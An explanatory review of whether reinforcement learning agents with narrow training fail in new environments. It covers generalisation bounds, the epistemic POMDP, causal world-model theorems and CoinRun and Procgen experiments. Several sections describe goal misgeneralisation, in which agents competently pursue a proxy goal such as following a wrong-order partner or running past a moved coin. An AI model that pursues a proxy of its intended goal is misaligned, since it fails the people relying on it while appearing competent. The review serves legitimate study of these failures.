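# Do reinforcement learning agents with little real-world exposure fail outside their training distribution?

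## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in some setting, receives a numerical score for the results, and learns to favour the actions that scored well. Developers have used the method to train robot controllers and programs that play Go and Atari games, and it is now a standard stage in building the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. Most training takes place in artificial settings such as game levels, physics simulators, mock shopping sites and automatically marked programming exercises, partly because agents need a great many trials to learn and real robots are slow and break.

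Agents trained this way encounter very little of the world, and a common claim holds that they therefore do badly, or competently do the wrong thing, outside the situations they practised in. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, put it bluntly in November 2025, in an interview that Dwarkesh Patel published as *Ilya Sutskever*: "These models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people." He compared the models of the time to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins, but becomes a less useful programmer than a classmate who practised for 100. He suspected that companies contribute to the problem by designing training exercises with the public tests in mind, perhaps unintentionally. This is a practitioner's diagnosis with no experiment behind it, and testing it requires defining some terms.

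### How an agent learns

A household robot loading dirty cups into a dishwasher gets an observation several times a second, made up of a camera image, the angles of its joints and perhaps the pressure on its fingertips. A policy, usually a neural network, turns what the robot has observed so far into an action, such as a command to the motors in its arm. The arm moves, the cup shifts or falls, and the robot gets a new observation. The environment is everything that responds to the robot, including the kitchen, the cups and their physics. An observation usually captures only part of the environment's state, since the camera cannot see a cup behind a cupboard door.

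The designers also write a rule for the reward, say 1 whenever a cup lands in the rack and 0 otherwise. The sum of the rewards over one attempt is the return. After many attempts, an algorithm adjusts the network so that the actions from high-return attempts become more probable, and the process repeats. This procedure gives the robot no definition of a cup. It reinforces any habit that raises the return during practice, including one that works only in the practice kitchens.

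The loop is the same when the agent is a language model, except that observations and actions are text. The agent might read the contents of a web page, then write out a click or a search query. A robot's policy often begins as random numbers, but a language model has already been pretrained to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, most of it from the internet. Sutskever described this material to Patel as "the whole world as projected by people onto text". Many developers then add supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate worked examples.

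Reinforcement fine-tuning then trains the model further. The model attempts a task, sometimes over thousands of steps, a grader scores the result, and the training algorithm applies that one score to every step of the attempt. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the model attempts the same task several times. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026, *Paying Less Generalization Tax*). If two of eight attempts succeed, the algorithm reinforces the actions in each success three times as strongly as it discourages the actions in each failure.

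The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that improvements in general-purpose AI increasingly come from techniques applied after pretraining, though larger pretraining runs still help.

The word "new" also has two meanings here, because the models are trained in two stages. An environment can be absent from a model's reinforcement learning but familiar from internet text. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) measures this familiarity with perplexity, a number that rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. For descriptions of the puzzle games Sokoban, FrozenLake and Sudoku, the model's perplexity was far above that of random guessing. It was much lower for WebShop, a mock shopping site, and ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator. A model that can handle ALFWorld the first time it is tested there may be relying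 on the many texts about kitchens in its earlier training data.

### The training distribution and the generalisation gap

The robot's designers would write a program that generates thousands of simulated kitchens with different layouts, cups and lighting. The training distribution is the range of these kitchens together with how often each kind appears. If only one kitchen in ten thousand has a glass worktop, glass worktops are out of distribution for most practical purposes, even though the robot has encountered one.

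Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sort what can vary for a robot into its sensors, its actuators (the motors and joints that carry out commands) and the dynamics of the world around it. They also separate noise, which changes from moment to moment, from settings such as the robot's mass or the friction of a joint, which can stay fixed throughout training and then differ in use.

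To find out how well a policy travels, researchers keep some environments out of training and use them only for testing. A zero-shot test allows no further training there. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard measure. Write $R(\pi, p)$ for the expected return of a policy $\pi$ when the environment $e$ comes from a distribution $p$:

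$$R(\pi, p) = \mathbb{E}_{e \sim p}\left[\text{return of } \pi \text{ in } e\right]$$

The generalisation gap is then the expected return on the training environments minus the expected return on the test environments:

$$\text{gap}(\pi) = R(\pi, p_{\text{train}}) - R(\pi, p_{\text{test}})$$

If the robot racks 90 of every 100 cups in its training kitchens and 60 of every 100 in the held-out ones, the gap is 30. A small gap does not necessarily mean that a robot generalizes well. A robot that moves at random racks no cups in any kitchen, so its gap is zero. A robot that has learned little of general use can also have a small gap if the test kitchens happen to be roomier and therefore easier. Kirk and colleagues therefore treat the gap as a supplement to the test score. The training score alone is an even worse guide. Zhao and colleagues found that choosing an algorithm by its return in training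 leads to the wrong choice when the aim is to do well elsewhere.

### Four ways for a situation to be new

The smallest step away from training is a new instance of the same environment, such as another kitchen from the same generator. Procgen, a suite of arcade-like games with computer-generated levels, is used to test this step. Researchers usually train an agent on 200 levels of a game and test it on the full range of levels.

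A new environment is a bigger change, as when the robot moves from the kitchen to a workshop with different objects, tasks and rules. What counts as a new environment is partly a matter of convention. Liu and colleagues treat shopping on Amazon and shopping on eBay as one domain, and solving mathematical problems as a different one.

The agent's interface, meaning what it observes and which actions it can take, can also change. *AgriManager* (Gui, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to irrigate and fertilise simulated crops, and treats interface changes separately from ordinary changes in weather, crop or price. One test withholds four of the 15 measurements the agent normally receives, and another cuts its available actions from 17 to 5. A conventional network has an input slot for each measurement and an output for each action, so it cannot run after either change. A language model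 can still run because it reads the new list in its prompt, though it may perform badly. The network's failure to run is due to how engineers built it, so it is very little evidence of how much of the world the network has seen.

Most people who make the claim have in mind the move from simulation to reality. Real grippers slip, real cameras pick up glare, and no simulator models every such detail. Roboticists call the resulting loss of performance the simulation-to-reality gap. They try to shrink it with domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's appearance and physics during training so that the real world looks like one more variation.

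This ordering by distance is rough. Gui and colleagues group the shift from simulation to reality with changes in weather and price, because the agent's inputs and outputs can stay the same in all of them. Several shifts can also happen at once. When they moved an agent from one crop simulator to another, the rules of plant growth changed, but so did the measurements, units, available actions and farm sites, and they could not attribute the resulting scores to any one of these changes.

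### Losing competence and keeping the wrong goal

An agent in an unfamiliar environment can fail by losing its competence or by competently pursuing the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both failures in a single agent, which moves around a simulated 3D world and has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes between episodes. During training, a partner bot visits the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learns to follow it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it lost competence and got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the partner with one that always took a wrong order, the agent steered around obstacles as skilfully as before but followed the partner and was penalised repeatedly. It did this even though its observations included the rewards it was getting and it could have avoided the penalties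 by standing still.

The second result is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. "Goal" here describes behaviour and does not imply that the agent wants anything. Shah and colleagues add the condition that the agent must be capable of the intended task in the new situation. Otherwise, the failure is one of competence.

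*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a game agent that was meant to collect a coin but kept running to the end of the level after the coin was moved. The paper gives two preconditions for this kind of failure. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and some proxy for the goal must correlate with the reward in training but not later. Very narrow training tends to fail the first condition, because the agent memorises a sequence of moves that stops working when something unexpected happens. Goal misgeneralisation therefore requires a training set that is broad in most respects but uniform in one that matters.

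So a remedy for one failure can leave the other unchanged or make it worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that plans using one learned model of how the world responds and another of what earns reward. Improving the first model makes the agent more competent in new environments, but if the second is biased, the agent also gets better at pursuing the wrong goal. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to predict which goal an agent will pursue based on how it was trained, using over 100 training pipelines and over 250 unfamiliar test environments.

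### The claim in four parts

The general claim bundles together several statements that could be true or false separately, and they need different evidence.

1. Training in few environments causes poor performance elsewhere. Formal results bear on this, and so do experiments that vary the number of training environments, hold the amount of training fixed and test every agent in the same held-out places.
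2. Broader training reduces the loss. This does not follow automatically from the first statement, since the extra environments may vary the wrong thing. Langosco and colleagues' training levels were all different from one another, apart from where the coin was.
3. Reality poses difficulties that simulation hides. Only trials in the real world can settle this. A training environment with a realistic theme is no substitute: Liu and colleagues found that practice on Sokoban, an abstract box-pushing puzzle, preserved a model's abilities elsewhere better than practice on ALFWorld's household chores, though they compared only four environments.
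4. The selectiveness of internet data passes into what models perceive. Some things are likelier than others to end up online (a selection effect), and people tend to record what is notable and leave out what is obvious (reporting bias). An audit of a dataset can establish that much. Whether a model inherits the distortion takes a test of the model, and whether an agent then acts worse because of it takes another.

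### Reading a score from a new environment

Most of the evidence is in tables that show an agent doing well where it trained and poorly somewhere else, but such a table alone is almost no help in judging whether the claim is true.

*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a language model with 3 billion parameters trained by reinforcement learning on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks. After training, the model scored 91.81 out of 100 on ALFWorld and 23.50 on SearchQA, which asks factual questions and supplies a search engine. It had scored 23.66 on SearchQA before any reinforcement learning, so the training barely changed its performance there, and the 68-point gap between the two scores does not measure a decline caused by training. SearchQA is also hard. A copy of the model trained on SearchQA itself scored only 41.78, and a larger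 one with 7 billion parameters scored 46.12.

A trained model should be compared with the same model before training, and this comparison sometimes shows that training made it worse. The larger model scored 28.59 on WebShop before training and 10.25 after training on BabyAI, a simple grid world. Xi and colleagues attribute the drop to the model's learned reliance on a list of available actions, which BabyAI provides at every step and WebShop does not.

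Gains should be interpreted with the same care. In one crop simulator, Gui and colleagues' untrained model got the output format wrong on every decision when it was made to reason before acting, so it scored the same as a farmer who does nothing. Training in other simulators raised that score, partly because the model learned to format its output correctly. A second useful comparison is with a specialist trained on the target environment, which gives some idea of how much there was to gain.

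Even a genuine loss in performance may have little to do with reinforcement learning. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of one language model to use software tools, one by imitating worked examples and the other by reinforcement learning, and then changed the tools. Both versions lost accuracy. When the researchers reversed the order in which two tools had to run, both versions often kept to the old order, even though the documentation stated the new one. The version trained by reinforcement learning held up better on several other changes. Attributing a failure to reinforcement learning requires such a comparison, which many studies do not include.

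A change in success rate can be measured in percentage points or relative to the starting rate. In Liu and colleagues' study, a model's success rate on WebShop fell from 34.4% to 15.0% after it trained on Sokoban. That is a drop of 19.4 percentage points, or 56.4% of the starting rate (19.4 divided by 34.4 is 0.564). Training on WebShop moved the Sokoban score from 12.5% to 12.8%, a rise of 0.3 points or 2.4%, which is too small to mean much on either measure. When the starting rate is low, a change that looks trivial in points can look dramatic in relative terms, and when it is near zero, neither measure is useful. The same starting model almost never completed a task in SciWorld, a simulated laboratory, so further training could hardly have made it worse there, and Liu and colleagues left those comparisons out.

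## What theory says about learning from few environments

If the dishwasher robot's test kitchens come from the same generator as its training kitchens, a standard result from statistics gives an upper bound on the generalisation gap, which falls as the number of training kitchens rises.

### One generator for training and testing

Suppose that every return lies between 0 and 1 (the fraction of cups racked, say) and that training picks the robot's policy from a finite list $\Pi$ of $|\Pi|$ policies. The generator supplies $n$ training kitchens, each independent of the others. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap for whichever policy training picks is at most

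$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The lecture notes *Finite Hypothesis Classes* (Dekel and Andrew, 2011) derive the formula in two steps. The first considers a single policy chosen before looking at any kitchen. Its training score is an average of $n$ independent numbers, so by Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the score differs from the true value by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. But training uses the scores to choose a policy, so it tends to choose one that scored well partly by luck. The second step therefore bounds the chance that at least one policy on the list is off by more than $\varepsilon$. This chance is at most the sum of the individual bounds, $2|\Pi|e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting that sum equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the formula.

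The lecture notes deal with prediction from examples. *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) applies this kind of reasoning to robots by treating each whole environment as one example.

With a million policies and $\delta = 0.05$, the logarithm is about 17.5, so the ceiling on the gap is 0.30 for 100 kitchens and 0.03 for 10,000. If the robot racks 90% of the cups in training, the formula guarantees about 60% elsewhere with 100 training kitchens and 87% with 10,000. The number of policies matters much less: going from a million to a trillion raises the ceiling for 100 kitchens from 0.30 to 0.40. Extra practice in the same 100 kitchens does not lower the ceiling, because $n$ is the number of kitchens, not attempts.

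This supports the first part of the claim only weakly. The formula allows a large gap when there are few environments, but it gives only an upper bound, and the real gap may be far smaller. For neural networks, the bound is often too high to be useful. A small network with a million weights, each stored in 32 bits, has $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, so the formula guarantees nothing until the agent has trained in about 11 million kitchens.

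Majumdar and his co-authors get better figures by replacing the count of policies in the bound with a penalty for how far training moves the policy from a starting point fixed in advance. With 1,000 simulated obstacle courses, their bound guaranteed that a ground robot would cross at least 87.9% of new courses without a collision. For a small drone, the guarantee was 88.6%, and the drone completed 18 of 20 real flights through unfamiliar obstacles in a netted area.

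An agent can score poorly even after unlimited training. *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL* (2022) proves this with environments that last a single step. Each environment rewards a different action, and the agent observes nothing that distinguishes them. With ten equally common environments, the best fixed policy earns 0.1 on average, while an agent that knew which environment it was in would earn 1. More training environments cannot help because they don't reveal which one the agent is in now.

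A good shared policy can be hard to find even when environments are similar. *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* (Malik, Li and Ravikumar, 2021) studies families of environments with nearly identical physics and rewards. Each environment was easy to solve alone, and one policy did well in all of them from the usual starting point. The paper proves that, in the worst case, finding such a policy still takes an impractically large number of trials. Learning became efficient when one policy was near-optimal from every state, and when the environments shared the same deterministic physics. These worst cases are mathematical constructions, and real environments such as ordinary kitchens may be much easier.

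All these guarantees depend on the generator staying the same. If the robot moves from kitchens to workshops, its training score is still a good estimate of how it would do in kitchens, when the designers now need to know how it will do in workshops. Majumdar and colleagues extend their bound to a changed distribution, but the designers must supply a cap on the size of the change, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence is large when environments that were rare in training become common. The bound adds the cap to a loss that runs from 0 to 1, so it guarantees nothing if the cap is 1 or more. If the robot can meet even one kind of kitchen that had zero probability in training, the divergence is infinite.

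### Not knowing which environment this is

Even when the generator stays the same, reinforcement learning has a difficulty that ordinary prediction lacks. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) illustrates it with a guessing game. The agent sees a picture of a garment and guesses its type. A correct guess ends the game. After each wrong guess, the agent loses a point and guesses again from the same picture.

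For the training pictures, the best policy is simply to name the right garment, and an agent with enough practice learns to do so. On an unfamiliar picture it may be unsure. Say that its training supports a probability of 0.40 for a shirt, 0.35 for a coat and 0.25 for a dress. A standard agent without memory picks "shirt", gets told that it is wrong, sees the same picture and picks "shirt" again. It fails forever 60% of the time. An agent that works by elimination tries the shirt, then the coat, then the dress, and always finishes. It needs

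$$1(0.40) + 2(0.35) + 3(0.25) = 1.85$$

guesses on average.

Ghosh and colleagues prove that the best strategy here is to try the labels from most to least probable, eliminating each one that fails. The best strategy without memory is to guess at random, choosing each label with chance proportional to the square root of its probability. In this example that takes about 2.97 guesses, hardly better than the 3 needed when guessing every label with equal chance. Most of the benefit of elimination therefore comes from remembering which labels have failed.

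In an experiment with the game, an agent trained on 10,000 pictures of clothing and had up to 20 guesses. On new pictures, it did worse than a version that guessed at random after its first mistake and a version that used a process of elimination. All three had done equally well in training, so the training scores gave no reason to prefer the two better strategies.

*Why generalization in RL is difficult* (Ghosh, 2021), a shorter account for general readers, describes the same failure in a maze. The agent can see the whole maze from above, so it has all the information it needs. But if it misjudges the route and walks into a wall, it will choose the same move again because what it sees has not changed.

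As in these examples, limited training leaves many possible worlds open. They all agree with what happened in training but differ in places the agent has not been. Testing the agent is like dropping it into one of these worlds at random without telling it which. A problem in which the agent could see everything relevant thus becomes one in which something relevant is hidden, known as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Ghosh and colleagues call this version the epistemic POMDP because the hidden part is what the agent doesn't know about its world. They prove that an agent's expected test score equals its expected score in the epistemic POMDP, provided that the probabilities assigned to the possible worlds are right.

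Doing well under this uncertainty can require behaviour that would be wrong in each of the possible worlds. For example, there might be two equally likely worlds and two buttons. The first button gives a reward of 1 in one world and −2 in the other, and the second button does the reverse. An agent trained to perfection in either world would always press the button that gives 1 there. But if an agent doesn't know which world it is in and cannot remember what happened last time, either button loses it half a point per press on average, so it does best by pressing neither.

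Calculating the probabilities of all possible worlds is infeasible for complicated problems, so Ghosh and colleagues approximate them with an ensemble of four policies, in a method called LEEP. Each policy trains on its own random, overlapping selection of the training levels, with a penalty for differing too much from the others. For each action, the combined policy takes the highest probability that any of the four gives it, then rescales the results to add up to 1. An action therefore stays possible if even one policy gives it a high probability.

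Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP on four Procgen games known for large generalisation gaps, with the usual 200 training levels. On new levels, it clearly beat PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and matched it in BigFish. LEEP's gap between training and new levels was smaller than PPO's in all four games. Both algorithms had the same number of levels to learn from, so some of PPO's shortfall came from how it used its experience. Training on few levels leaves an agent uncertain about new ones, and an algorithm that ignores this uncertainty generalises worse. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that LEEP's four policies only crudely approximate all the worlds consistent with 200 levels. The experiment cannot show how much of the remaining gap a better approximation would remove.

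### What an agent must have learned to cope with change

A different line of theory starts from an agent that already copes with change and works out what it must know. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, measure success by regret, the shortfall in expected score compared with the best possible policy. Their theorem has four main premises:

1. The environment consists of variables that affect one another through cause and effect, and the description includes any common causes.
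2. The agent makes one decision, based on some of these variables, and the decision does not change the variables that determine its score. Diagnosis fits this premise. Loading a dishwasher does not, because moving one cup affects what the robot can do next.
3. The best decision depends on how the environment behaves, so at least some changes call for a different policy.
4. The agent has low regret under a large set of shifts, and it knows which shift has occurred.

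From these premises, Richens and Everitt prove that the agent's policy contains an approximate causal model of everything that influences its score. The model's errors shrink to zero as the regret does. The result holds for almost all environments, except finely balanced cases in which a variable has no effect on the expected score.

The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. Suppose that treating a patient beats waiting by 3 points under one shift and loses by 7 under another. If the first shift occurs with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.3, the two options are equally good, and an ideal agent changes its decision at that mixture. An observer who finds this switching point learns the 7 to 3 ratio without looking inside the agent. Repeating this with many mixtures recovers the causal structure and the probabilities.

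An example shows why correlations are not enough. Infection causes fever, so the two usually occur together in a hospital's records. If a doctor moves to a ward where every patient takes a drug that lowers fever, the doctor cannot tell from those records alone whether the drug has also made infection rarer. The doctor also needs to know that infection causes fever, not the reverse. Richens and Everitt use a similar case and point out that a medical AI would need the same knowledge to do as well as the doctor.

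In this theorem, a shift is a change to one or more variables that does not depend on the values of the others. Examples include moving an object, adding noise to a measurement, fixing a variable at one value, hiding an input, and random mixtures of these changes. The theorem does not cover new goals, new kinds of variables, or selection effects in the data. Shifts are easier to handle when the agent is told about them, so an agent that can handle unannounced shifts of the same kind must also have a causal model.

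The theorem does not specify how many environments an agent needs. A few could be enough if they happen to vary the right things. Even a million could be too few if two causal models fit the data from all of them equally well, because more data of the same sort does not distinguish the models. The agent then needs interventions or an additional assumption. Acting in the world helps because pushing a cup is an intervention, unlike watching a video of one, but a robot can push only what it can reach.

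The theorem applies only to agents that succeed under changes to all the environment's variables, which is more than most users would need from, for example, a dishwasher robot. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that is robust to fewer shifts needs only part of the causal model, though they do not prove it.

Their second premise rules out most of what reinforcement learning is for. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, drop it, and consider agents whose actions change the state of the world. Here the agent faces new goals in one fixed environment. A world model, in their sense, is an estimate of the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action. They prove that any agent that can reliably achieve goals made up of several steps must contain one. If the agent can handle goals of up to $n$ steps, and its success rate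 is always at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible, then the error in its estimate of a probability $P$ is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With $\delta = 0.1$ and an event that happens half the time, the permitted error is 0.24 for goals of 11 steps and 0.07 for goals of 101 steps. An agent that plans only one step ahead need not have a world model.

The theorem is compatible with a competent agent acting as if a rare event never happens. For an event with a 1% probability, the permitted error at 101 steps is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself. A narrowly trained agent can therefore score well on ordinary tasks while knowing nothing about unusual ones.

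Richens and colleagues tested the theory in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour and extracted a world model from each agent's choices. The models' average error fell roughly in line with the formula as the agents mastered longer goals, even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions.

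They conclude from the two theorems together that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. For example, if two things always change at the same time, an agent can plan perfectly well without knowing which causes the other, but it needs to know once something interferes with one of them. They also infer that training an agent to handle a wide range of long tasks in the real world is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world, so agents will have to keep learning in places where such a model can't feasibly be learned in advance.

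Their proof assumes that the agent sees the full state of the environment, but a robot with a camera sees only part of it. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that act partly at random. It also shows that somewhat less general agents must contain a world model.

### When a compact representation carries over

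A world model can leave out a lot. In *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Mustakim and Lehnert (2026) study agents that group their experiences into a small number of abstract states and treat everything in a group alike.

One example is a version of the children's game of hot and cold. The agent moves around an infinite grid looking for a goal, and after each move it learns only whether it got closer to the goal or farther from it. In training it always starts within three steps of the goal. In one test it starts 50 steps away, where every position is new. But the agent does not need to know its position. Eight abstract states, one for each direction it might need to head, are enough for it to find the goal in nearly the shortest time.

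In the experiment, the agent remembered only its last few moves and the responses to them. With a memory of one or two moves, it made many mistakes because it could not tell which way to go. A memory of four moves worked much better, but performance fell again with longer ones. A long memory identifies particular positions, and many of the sequences that came up 50 steps from the goal had never occurred in training. When the agent had no matching entry, it moved at random.

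The paper's theorem splits the agent's test loss into two parts. One comes from grouping together situations that require different actions, and the other from the difference between training and test that remains after the grouping. Transfer works when both are small. The original situations in training and test can then be entirely different, as the grid positions were, as long as the abstract states behave the same way and the agent encountered the important ones in training.

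No learning algorithm can close the second part when training contains nothing relevant to the test. Mustakim and Lehnert give the example of an agent that learns long division and then has to navigate a complicated space. Small omissions can be just as damaging. In another of their tasks, a sign at the start points left or right towards the goal. An agent that trained with both signs could walk any distance in the correct direction, but one that had seen only the right-pointing sign would have no basis for interpreting the left-pointing one, even if it had trained on longer or more numerous corridors.

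Mustakim and Lehnert suggest that agents may need tighter limits on their internal states, and that making models larger may not bring this kind of generalisation. Their results do not yet establish this. They chose the groupings by hand and computed the hot-and-cold policy by listing every short history, so neither example shows a network discovering a good grouping for itself. A large network could also learn to use very few abstract states, since its number of weights does not determine how many distinctions it makes.

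### What experiments have to settle

To apply any of these results to a real robot, its designers would need to know how much its training environments differ from those where it will be used. They can calculate the divergence between two programs that generate simulated kitchens, because they wrote both, but nobody has a formula for the distribution of real kitchens. Majumdar and colleagues consider it extremely challenging to specify a distribution over real environments, so their basic method relies on examples. Those examples must come from the setting where the robot will work, because the guarantee doesn't cover other settings.

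Theory also does not predict which policy a network will learn when several earn the same reward in training. In Langosco and colleagues' coin game, the agent could earn the same training reward by running to the end of the level or by going to the coin, and the bound for finite lists applies equally to both policies. The causal-model theorem does not predict which one the agent will learn either, because it takes the agent's goal as given.

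Policies can also share a goal but differ in how much computation they use. *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constructs a set of tasks in which a policy with a small, fixed amount of computation is perfect on every training task but scores zero on infinitely many longer ones. A policy with more computation solves them all. Since both policies earn the same training return, which one an agent learns depends on the network's design, the learning algorithm and the order of the agent's experience. To find out, researchers have to train agents and test them outside the training tasks.

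## Experiments with agents in games and mazes

Until about 2018, researchers commonly tested game-playing agents on the same levels the agents had practised on, so a high score could come from skill or from a memorised sequence of moves. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced a platform game called CoinRun to distinguish the two. The character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right, and touching an obstacle ends the attempt. A program builds each level from a number, so researchers can produce as many levels as they need and test agents on ones they haven't practised on.

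### How many levels an agent needs

The team trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, plus one agent that got a freshly generated level on every attempt. Every agent practised for 256 million time steps, so those with fewer levels repeated them more often. The researchers did this with a small neural network and with a deeper one, and ran each experiment five times. These are the average percentages of levels solved:

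| Training levels | Small network: training levels | Small network: new levels | Deeper network: training levels | Deeper network: new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

When trained on 100 levels, both networks solved almost all of those levels and about two-thirds of new ones. Training on 4,000 levels reduced the deeper network's generalisation gap from 33 points to under 2. The small network still had a gap of 12 points at 4,000 levels and needed 16,000 to get below 2.

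The agents in each column differed only in their training levels, so the poor scores on new levels must come from training on too few levels. Comparing two finished products could not establish this, because products differ in many ways at once. A few thousand training levels were nearly enough here. That is far fewer than the 11 million environments that the formula for finite lists of policies requires before it guarantees anything about a network with a million weights.

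The number of training levels needed to close the gap varied between games. In randomly generated mazes, where the agent saw only the cells around it and had to remember the rest, an agent trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of those mazes and 68% of new ones. The gap was still 12 percentage points with 16,000 training mazes, and it took 64,000 to reduce it to 1. In a harder version of CoinRun with coins scattered over many platforms, the gap almost vanished at 6,400 levels, with average scores of 11.7 in training and 11.4 on new levels. The agent still had a lot to learn despite this small gap, since training on unlimited levels raised both scores to about 16.

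Even with the training set fixed at 500 CoinRun levels, agents did better on new levels when the researchers covered random parts of the screen with coloured rectangles during training. Replacing some of the agent's chosen actions with random ones helped even more, perhaps because a memorised sequence of moves is useless once something interrupts it.

A year later, most of the same team extended the test to the 16 games of Procgen in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019). They trained agents on 100 to 100,000 levels of each game. In almost every game, agents with small training sets did much worse on new levels than on their training levels, and they needed up to 10,000 levels to close the gap. In many games, adding levels beyond some point also raised scores on the training levels. The researchers think the agents learned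 skills on easy levels that they could use on hard ones.

The researchers also gave agents the levels in a fixed order, as many Atari games do. The agents became competent at the first several levels and appeared to be making progress. When the researchers shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

### Familiar dangers in new places

A low average score can result from harmless failures or from damaging ones. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, separated the two with a small grid containing a goal and one square of lava. The agent uncovered the map as it moved. The researchers counted running out of time as an acceptable failure and stepping into the lava as a catastrophe. Every layout had the same rules and the same danger, and the agents had plenty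 of experience of lava in training.

Even after training on 1,000 layouts, a standard agent still walked into lava on new ones. Averaging the outputs of nine separately trained networks reduced these catastrophes. An additional network that learned to recognise and block dangerous moves also reduced them, but it seemed overcautious and stopped some attempts that might have succeeded.

Combining five agents did not significantly improve performance in a simplified CoinRun with lava pits and 10 to 200 training levels. OATML, the Oxford research group behind the study, suspects that the combined agent switched between its members' plans from step to step. A jump takes about five steps to land and the character cannot change course in the air, so an inconsistent plan can be fatal. Disagreement among the five agents helped predict a fall one step ahead, at least after training on 10 levels, and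 the researchers suggest using it to call for human help. But in this game, such a warning may well come when the character is already in the air.

### Getting more from the same levels

In *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to improve generalisation without simply adding training environments. They trained simulated robots under a single setting of the physics and tested them in 100 others, where two properties such as mass and friction ranged from a tenth to three times their usual values. A one-legged hopping robot scored 622 on average. Training the same algorithm on 26 settings (a form of domain randomisation) raised this to 1,260.

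The researchers' own method reached 1,674 while training under only one setting. It used an evolutionary search to adjust the reward and 25 additional settings only to score the resulting policies. Both this method and ordinary training on 26 settings also beat the original agent on the other three bodies, and ordinary training did best on two of them. Each average comes from only five runs. The researchers acknowledge that some of their method's gain may come from choosing the best of many policies, regardless of the reward. Performance dropped sharply when both physical properties went far beyond the range used for scoring.

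*Leveraging weights signals* (Moulin, Elbers and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that predicts from an agent's weights how well the agent will do in new environments. Adding this prediction to the training objective produced agents that generalised better in CoinRun and in a simple grid maze. To build the CoinRun predictor, however, the researchers first trained 3,000 agents and tested each on 500 unfamiliar levels. Information from other environments therefore still entered the process indirectly, as it did in the evolutionary search.

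A third approach changes how the agent plans. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built agents that focus on the few parts of a scene relevant to their next decision and break long tasks into shorter ones, which improved performance outside the training tasks. Zhao also found that many planning agents pursue imagined situations they can never reach, and that teaching agents to reject such targets helped. These results, like those from the ensemble that Ghosh and colleagues derived from the epistemic POMDP, suggest that agents do worse on new levels partly because of how they use their experience.

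### When the coin moved

The agents in these tests mostly failed by losing competence. In the coin experiment, Langosco and colleagues instead produced goal misgeneralisation in agents trained on ordinary CoinRun levels, where the coin is at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to random places within reach, the agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ran on to the end.

A character that runs to the right will pick up many coins by accident, so the raw success rate is misleading. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, and the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels. A script that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The agent's small advantage could come entirely from avoiding monsters and lava.

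In normal levels, an agent that had learned to go right would behave the same as one that had learned to go to the wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable to find out which the agents had learned. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it kept going through it. But the agent's critic, the part of the algorithm that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. Two parts of the same agent had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

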